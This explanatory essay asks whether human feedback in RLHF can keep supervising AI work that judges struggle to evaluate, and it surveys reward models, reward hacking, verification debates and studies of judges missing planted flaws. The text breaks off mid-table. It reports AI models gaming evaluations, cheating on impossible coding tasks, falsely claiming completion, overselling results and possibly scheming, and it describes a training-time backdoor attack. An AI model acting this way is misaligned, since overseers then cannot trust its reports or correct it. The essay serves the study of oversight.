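# Why human feedback may fail on tasks that are hard to evaluate, and how evaluations are gamed

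## How are human judgements used to train AI, and what would it mean for them to stop scaling?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and other large developers of language models, which generate text in reply to written requests, have used it too.

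Training on human judgements suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Most people can say which of two answers helped them more, even though no one can define a helpful answer precisely enough for a computer to score it. Because the method relies on their judgement, it works only as far as they can tell good work from bad, and developers now ask models for work that few people can check line by line, such as whole codebases. Human feedback "scales" if it keeps working as the tasks get harder.

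### One prompt, two answers

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the rest into three steps. Developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the policy, the model that will eventually answer users, against that reward model.

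Suppose we ask the policy how many people must be in a room before it is more likely than not that two of them share a birthday. It produces two answers. One is 23, which is correct, with a terse probability calculation. The other is 183, with a friendly explanation that this is just over half of 365.

In the collection step, a judge sees both answers and picks one. A judge who does the arithmetic picks 23, but one who is in a hurry and has never seen the puzzle may well pick 183, because the explanation is clear and the number feels right. Either way, the developers record the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI did this for about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed.

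People are far too slow to judge every answer that a policy produces during training, so a second model has to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

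$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. If the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer "183" and 0.5 to the answer "23", the predicted chance that a judge prefers 183 is 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

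$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose 183 and 1.70 if the judge chose 23. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the birthday question. If 70% of judges prefer 183, the loss is lowest when the score for 183 is about 0.85 higher than the score for 23, and adding more judges of the same kind only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

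Finally, developers train the policy $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and developers choose $\beta$ to set how heavily to penalise that movement. The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives only the two birthday answers, each equally often, and the reward for 183 is higher by 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy answers 183 in 70% of cases, the same share as among the judges. With $\beta = 0.1$,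 it answers 183 in more than 99.9% of cases, far exceeding the judges' preference. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often end up producing nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly.

### Quality, approval and the imitation of approval

Arguments about RLHF can easily confuse three measures of how good an answer is. True quality is how an ideal judge with unlimited time and knowledge would rate the answer. Human approval is how good it looks to the people who actually judge it. The reward model's score approximates that approval, and is the only one of the three that the policy is trained on.

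Each pair has a gap between its members. Call the distance between true quality and approval the judging gap, and the distance between approval and the reward model's score the imitation gap. The distance from true quality all the way to the score is then the total gap. If all three quantities sit on one scale, with $q$ for quality and $a$ for approval, the total is a simple sum:

$$r - q = (r - a) + (a - q).$$

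In the birthday example, the judging gap is the hurried judges' preference for 183. There would also be an imitation gap if the reward model had learned a preference for long answers that the judges don't share. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications of the method. A policy can exploit either gap to raise its score without raising true quality, which researchers call reward hacking. An evaluation is gamed when the policy exploits the judging gap, so that the person is fooled and the reward model has faithfully copied the person's judgement.

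The main difference between the two gaps is that the imitation gap is easier to detect. A developer can measure it by setting aside some human comparisons and checking how well the reward model predicts them. The judging gap has no such routine test, because measuring it requires someone who knows better than the judges. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the policy's outputs. This test relies on human approval, as the training did, so the two tend to fail in the same cases.

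### From scarce judges to outmatched ones

The original concern was that human time is scarce. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named "scalable oversight" as one of five practical research problems and illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on both by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections, which it assumes give the right verdict, with many quick checks, and having the system learn which quick checks predict that verdict.

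One approach on their list was to train a model to predict the reward. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. For example, people can tell which of two attempts by a simulated hopping robot looks more like a backflip, even though they cannot show it how to move its joints. The judges compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the contractors among them usually chose within three to five seconds. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a scoring rule, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the rule itself. Across the experiments,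 people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The same paper also reports two informative failures. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. The comparisons in that experiment came from a program that read the true score, so the judging was perfect and the failure came entirely from the imitation gap. The researchers had collected all the comparisons at the start, so none covered the agent's later behaviour. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed the problem. In another game, Qbert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. That looks like a judging gap, even though playing Qbert doesn't require superhuman ability.

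Within a few years, "scalable oversight" came to refer to a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The thorough inspection that the 2016 paper relied on is no longer reliable, because the inspector may not understand the work well enough to judge it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both meanings and lists them as separate difficulties: the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour to evaluate.

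In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to fellow researchers, Leike graphed task difficulty against AI progress. One line rises as models become able to do harder tasks, while the other, the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate, stays flat. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. This was a forecast, not based on any measurement of where that point lies, and the flat line is also an assumption. People can take longer, specialise and use better tools, and the case against human feedback depends on how far these measures raise the line.

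### Too expensive, too noisy, or wrong in one direction

To say that human feedback "does not scale" can therefore mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

"Stop scaling" can mean that good judgements cost too much, as with the office robot. More money helps, and so does anything that gets more training out of each judgement, especially a reward model.

Saying that human judgements stop scaling can mean that they are too noisy. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, even when the better clip is obvious. Collecting more judgements reduces the effect of this kind of noise. If each judge has a 60% chance of picking the better answer and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to many comparisons averages out random errors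 in a similar way.

It can also mean that judgements are wrong in a consistent direction. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right instead of 60%, as might happen with the birthday question, the majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time, and hiring more judges makes the outcome worse. This is systematic error, a mistake that judges share and repeat. The Bradley–Terry formula treats it the same way as a sincere and correct preference.

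In practice these kinds overlap. Hurried judges may agree on 183, but most of them would abandon it after ten minutes with a calculator, so their systematic error is partly a cost problem. The claim that human feedback *cannot* scale requires an error that persists even with more time, better information and more expert judges.

### What "fundamental" means in the Casper taxonomy

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. They labelled a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if it could be overcome only by a method that is no longer RLHF.

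Ten of the 23 problems concern human feedback, and six of those ten count as tractable. These six include careless mistakes, unrepresentative or malicious judges, and judges who cannot see everything that matters. In the survey's example of poor visibility, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it as a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it seemed to be grasping it. Although that evaluation was gamed, the problem is tractable because developers can show the judges more of the scene.

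The other four count as fundamental. One is that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well. Casper and colleagues argue that because human intelligence is limited, people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time, and that their errors in judging superhuman systems would be very hard to model. The limits are hard to dispute in principle, but the argument doesn't show which tasks lie beyond them. Another fundamental problem is that judges can be misled. The reward model learns to predict approval, so a policy gains whenever it wins approval for something bad, for example by sounding sure of a wrong answer.

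The remaining two are trade-offs. Better feedback costs more, so a fixed budget forces choices, such as whether to pay for judgements of long conversations. According to the survey, RLHF is likely to work less well on such conversations as a result. Richer forms of feedback also take more effort. A comparison is quick to make but doesn't record how strongly the judge felt. Suppose a judge always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where the judge overlooks its merit. A wins 60% of comparisons, although B averages 4 even on the judge's own valuations. Numerical scores would capture the difference, but people find them harder to give and to keep consistent.

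Of these four problems, difficult tasks and misled judges matter most for scaling, because both can produce systematic errors that training then amplifies. The two trade-offs matter less, since they apply to almost any data collection and a bigger budget eases both.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues call the line between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", and they class careless mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them. The line also depends on what counts as RLHF. They class the problem of difficult tasks as fundamental because, in their view, solving it means giving up human feedback as RLHF uses it. But an AI model could help a human judge by pointing out possible errors, and someone who sees that as an improvement within RLHF would call the same problem tractable while agreeing with them on the facts.

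### Human judgement in training in 2026

RLHF was the central part of the training recipe in 2022, but Lambert describes it as one of several parts in the September 2026 version of his textbook. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They next tune it to preferences, the stage that includes RLHF, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the score. Lambert says that preference tuning mostly shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, while the newest advances come from verifiable rewards.

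Published recipes show the shift from human preferences toward automatic checks. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied entirely on a reward model of human preferences. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then a small final stage of automatic checks on some 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reversed the emphasis for its reasoning model R1, training it at length on checkable reasoning problems and using preference reward models only in the last stage to polish the result. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models for different domains and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine such specialists.

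Human judgement has also moved to other parts of the process. In AI feedback, a model compares the answers, and people decide which model to trust and what to tell it. With rubrics, experts list what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, and a model grades answers against the list. Lambert treats this as AI feedback specific to a prompt. Even for an automatic check, someone has to choose what to test. In each case, a person judges once and software applies that judgement many times, which lowers the cost and removes much of the noise. But systematic errors remain. If an expert leaves something out of a rubric, the model won't check for it in any answer it grades with that rubric.

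Developers of the strongest models do not publish full training recipes, so it is hard to establish how much direct human comparison still goes into them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings on methods for supervising work beyond the judges' own ability, but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. Automatic checks are replacing human judges on crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on. A growing share of the tasks left to human judges are therefore fuzzy ones, which lack such criteria and where a judging gap is hardest to detect.

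## Is judging a piece of work easier than doing it?

The case that human feedback cannot scale comes down to four premises:

1. Models will do work that lies beyond the competence of the people who judge it.
2. On such work, the judges will sometimes approve bad outputs and reject good ones.
3. Some of these mistakes will be systematic, so that most judges make the same one.
4. A model trained on the judges' approval will learn to produce whatever their systematic mistakes reward.

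If all four conditions hold, training produces work that looks better than it is on the tasks where people are least able to notice. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Some researchers object to premise 1 because models are not yet too capable for people to judge. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still understand what models did by reading the record, and needed AI help with long records only because there was so much to read. His colleague Jan Leike said much the same in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Both expect this to change, and both wrote before the stronger models of late 2026 came out. Leike adds that people may never have to supervise a superhuman system directly. Instead, they need a model as good as human experts at alignment research, the study of how to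 make AI systems do what people intend. Those experts could check its work because it is in their own field, and the model could then work out how to align its more capable successors.

Premise 2 fails if people can grade work they could never produce, either because judging is so much easier than doing or because AI assistants and automatic checks help them. Premise 3 fails if the judges' mistakes are independent, or if institutions correct them in time. Against premise 4, an optimist can hope that a model learns what good work is from tasks that people judge well, and applies it to tasks that they judge badly.

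### Problems whose answers are easy to check

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares this with building a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

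Computer scientists have a formal version of this contrast. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem $L$ is in NP if there is a fast checker $V$ such that, for every instance $x$,

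$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a short } w \text{ with } V(x,w) = 1.$$

For a Sudoku on a grid of any size, $x$ is the puzzle and $w$ is the completed grid. If the problem is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length, $w$ is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have no fast method of solution even though a certificate can be checked quickly.

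Leike, then at OpenAI, made a much broader case that judging work is easier than doing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

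That figure is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them by chance. Agreement is also different from accuracy, since both committees may like the same flawed paper for the same reason. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He also gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample, since buyers have no laboratory to test them and the market is full of products that don't contain what is listed on the label.

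Leike also has an argument that doesn't depend on the reviewing data. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so research by people would struggle too. This makes it likely that experts can judge some alignment research, but not that they can judge all of it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) still maintained that alignment research in particular is easier to evaluate than to generate, but he called the question of what good alignment research is "a really difficult question".

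### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

People often read too much into the conjecture that P and NP differ. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture implies only that solving can be hard *when checking is easy*. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this point in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 backflip study, and offered a counterexample in which checking is harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

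Christiano replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to accept an impenetrable one, and can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. He thought that most people's intuitions came from everyday delegation anyway, where checking work is easier than doing it. People can recognise a good computer-science paper more easily than they can write one, and physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics fits the observations far more easily than they could have invented it.

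Sending work back helps only when judges notice that they are confused. The hurried judge who preferred 183 in the birthday example felt no confusion, so would not have sent the answer back. Experts can make the same kind of mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

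Wentworth and Christiano also argued about computer security. Wentworth said that writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's program has no holes. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is harder, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. A single input on which the program fails is enough to prove that it has a flaw, whereas proving that it has none requires showing that it behaves correctly on every input, and there may be no short proof of that.

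Leike relies on the same asymmetry when he proposes that a second model look for bugs in a large codebase. If that model names a faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a person can check the report without searching the whole codebase. However, confirming the reported bugs doesn't show whether the model missed others, so the person still depends on how well it searches.

Wentworth suspected that hard-to-confirm flaws could be common without anyone knowing, because people would fail to recognise the examples. Christiano proposed looking at cases where the truth becomes known. If someone claims to have found a security hole and nobody can follow the reasoning, the claimant can still prove it by breaking into the system. He had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He found that laypeople could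 recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is encouraging, but contest entries are small programs written by humans.

The two men's disagreement matters most when the worker is trying to impress the judge. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier outline of his plan, one commenter objected that rewarding research for looking promising also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Christiano has argued that doing the work honestly is usually easier than faking it. For example, a firm that tries its hardest to make computer chips that people will *think* are useful will typically make useful chips, because a convincing fake is harder to build. This seems right for chips, which customers can test by running them, but wrong for the birthday question, where the fake answer needs only a friendly paragraph about half of 365. Premise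 4 is therefore strongest for tasks where good work is hard to produce but a good impression is easy to make.

### Easier, but still too hard

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth later traced most of his differences with Christiano over AI to their views on how easy it is to check work. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find flaws that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't know to look for those flaws when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to remove them. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to turn out badly for the same reason.

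One commenter reported the opposite experience, in which learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they hadn't noticed. The same commenter pointed out that buyers have limited time, and that a purchase can improve their lives even if months of research would have turned up something better. People gain so much by relying on one another's work that civilisation depends on it. This is a good defence of delegation, but a purchase only has to leave the buyer better off, whereas a training comparison has to rank the better product above the worse one.

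Large codebases can be especially hard to judge. Reviewers normally run a program to see whether it works, but that isn't safe if they suspect it contains malicious code. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the flaw. He also describes an attack in which a malicious model plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

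Long-range plans are hard to judge because the evidence arrives after the decision, if at all. Leike doubts that society has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show what went wrong. Wentworth imagines 100 workers on an expensive project that succeeds only if all of them do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker who built one component still doesn't know whether that component caused the failure.

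Arguments that rest on unfamiliar concepts pose a different problem, because a judge can follow every step and still not know whether the concepts fit the world. Wentworth says that even a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator best served his long-term values would not help him, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), uses the term "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate. A judge of such work has little to go on except the argument itself.

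In many of these cases, checking the work may well be easier than doing it but still too hard for the judges. The NeurIPS reviewers spent 12 hours on work that took 1,000 hours, or 1.2% of the time. At that ratio, work that would take people 100,000 hours would need 1,200 hours of review, or about seven months of one person working full-time. Premise 2 can hold even when checking is easier than doing, because judges will make mistakes whenever checking takes more time or knowledge than they have.

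### Why a larger panel may not help

Hiring more judges helps only if each is right more often than not, as the earlier panels of 101 judges showed. In general, if an odd number $n$ of judges vote on which of two outputs is better, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

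When 25 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, and about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell these panels apart, because both split 15 to 10 on average.

The formula assumes that the judges err independently. Real judges share schooling, instructions and blind spots, so their errors tend to be correlated. Suppose each of the 25 judges is still right 60% of the time overall, but half of the questions contain a trap. Each judge is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on those with a trap. The majority then gets nearly every ordinary question right but only about 2% of the trap questions, for a total of 51%, which is worse than a single judge's 60%.

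Averaging numerical ratings runs into a similar limit. If any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, a panel of $n$ reduces the noise in the average rating only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of just 0.1, a panel of 25 is worth about seven independent judges, and no panel of any size is worth more than ten. Adding a different kind of judge can help more than adding another of the same kind. But if one expert recognises the trap and 24 colleagues do not, a majority vote discards the expert's answer. The developer has to know in advance whom to trust.

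### Fuzzy tasks and the errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. All four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow from Leike a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is right. Writing the code for an experiment is also crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such clear criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as easy to judge, since people can give a reliable training signal for it. They worry about *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy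 tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Even experts often find research hard to judge precisely. In 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 questions that each ask which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the designers deliberately looked for cases on which people agree. This disagreement shows that expert judgements are noisy, but not whether they are also systematically wrong.

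In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new agents are scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Deciding how much these proxies reveal is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

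Sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming but may all rest on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, an assessor starts with even odds, and each paper on its own doubles the odds that the agent is safe. An assessor who treats the papers as independent ends up with a 0.1% probability of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers uninformative, the probability is about 5%.

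Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

1. Training optimises AI research for human approval more strongly than human research, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers overlook.
2. Agents may make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model that is taking it.
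3. Agents that share weights, data and training methods are likely to share errors as well.
4. Agents produce so much research that an assessment may draw on far more evidence, with connections that are hard to trace. Reviewers may also have to hurry.
5. Solutions for superhuman systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, because they use new concepts or rules of thumb that a model has learned from vast amounts of data.

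Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Copies of one model are clearly less independent than a group of separate people, and reviewers already struggle with the amount of work they have to check. Mistakes unlike those a person would make could make judging harder or easier, since some will look absurd to a human reader and be easy to catch. Future systems might make arguments that nobody can follow, but this is conjecture.

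Bowkis and colleagues do have evidence that models misreport their work. In developers' own tests from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the same month, describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. In all these cases, though, somebody caught the model. To find out how often errors get past reviewers, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answer and the reviewers don't.

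### Trial, error and institutions

Poor judgement hasn't stopped science from progressing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they lacked evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to explain how repeated trials correct errors of judgement, as researchers build on a hypothesis, discover that it fails and revise it. The process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are harder to verify with confidence.

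This kind of correction requires failures that people can survive and learn from. If an overly optimistic safety assessment leads a developer to deploy a dangerous system, the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to perform these tasks well the first time, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how large the risk is. In most other work, mistakes come to light without a catastrophe. A company that ships faulty software hears from its customers, and one that hires a bad head of marketing eventually sees it in the sales figures. A judge's mistake on such tasks may last for months, but developers can eventually learn from it and improve later training.

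Institutions also judge work that no single member could judge alone. Leike points out that people who run companies have to evaluate experts in unfamiliar fields when deciding where to spend money. A member of his audience, who often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity, described getting two of them to argue. These methods are evidence against premise 3 because they can expose errors that a single judge would miss.

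They work best when the people involved make different mistakes. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* that science is trustworthy because separate groups err independently and criticise one another. He said a field staffed by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. He also thought that fuzzy decisions arise throughout the work, even in choosing what to plot, so there are too many to double-check them all.

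Leike agreed that correlated errors were worth worrying about. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and adjust the agents' instructions. He thought most of the small decisions didn't matter much. He also admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of 2025.

Ordinary RLHF makes little use of the later evidence that helps institutions judge work well. Scientists can wait for other groups to repeat an experiment, and a company can watch its sales for a year before deciding whether a strategy worked. A judge in RLHF usually compares two answers once, and the developer trains on that choice before there has been time to find out which answer was better in practice.

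## How well do people judge difficult AI work?

To measure how often judges are wrong, researchers need to know the right answer when the judges don't. They can plant a flaw in otherwise good work, use outputs that a counterexample has already refuted, or have specialists inspect the results afterwards. If none of these is possible, they can at least check whether experts agree.

Judges can go wrong for four reasons. If they have too little time, developers can pay for more of it. If they lack information, developers can show them the sources, the code or the test results. If they lack expertise, they need training, specialist colleagues or some other help. Fluency, length or a confident tone may also sway judges, who then need a way to test the work that doesn't depend on its presentation. Casper and colleagues distinguish much the same reasons.

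### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors at OpenAI to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of stories and articles. The contractors had no time limit. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of up to about 2,900 words. Some summaries contained a deliberate mistake, which their writers had recorded and had tried to make both serious and slow to notice.

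Judges working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Casper and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that people miss over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. The judges had no time limit, but they took only up to about ten minutes, and their instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. At 250 words a minute, the longest passages take almost twelve minutes to read. Some judges probably missed flaws because they hadn't read the relevant part.

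Other judges saw the same kinds of summaries along with eight criticisms written by a model, some of them wrong. These judges found the planted flaw 45% of the time and took about as long as unassisted judges. They did not simply accept the model's criticisms. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted judges' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted judges. On summaries written by the model itself, unassisted judges found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted judges found one 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. This suggests the unassisted ratings were too generous.

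All the judges already had the full passage, so the criticisms helped by directing their attention to where they should look. Even with this help, the judges missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that Saunders and colleagues describe as not very hard for people.

Judges in the experiment also found nothing wrong with more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. These summaries had no answer key, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from better summaries and how much from flaws that were harder to see. When Saunders and colleagues picked the better of two summaries, they got better results using the model's own numerical scores than using its written criticisms. The scores apparently reflected problems that the criticisms did not mention.

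### Insecure code that works

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied people who had to judge a model's work while using it. They gave 47 programmers, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. Thirty-three of the programmers could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. Two of the researchers then checked every solution for security mistakes.

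In one task, participants had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The AI assistant often produced code that checked whether the path began with that name. A path such as `/safedir/../private` passes this check but leads outside the folder. Only 12% of the participants with an assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without one.

The assisted group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed, but on average rated its solutions as more secure on all five. Members of that group who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

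The effect on security is less certain than it looks from the percentages. On the folder task, only four people in each group wrote a secure solution. Across all tasks, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance after Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a milder result from Sandoval and colleagues, whose assisted participants produced about 10% more security bugs in C than the control group. Perry and colleagues found no clear difference on their one C task.

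The experiment also measures more than judgement, because people with an assistant may have searched the web less and so missed the warnings that others found there. But it does show how an incomplete test can reassure people. One participant confirmed that the assistant's code worked and submitted it without checking whether it was secure.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can now hand a whole task to an agent and review the finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people doing this on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained why. On the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect that broke one requirement.

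The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied.

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. Rerunning the example from the instructions would not reveal the defect.

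Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success.

Most of the people who failed had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond running the supplied tests. Their checks fell short at different points:

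| Furthest point reached in the 43 failures | Attempts |
|---|---:|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
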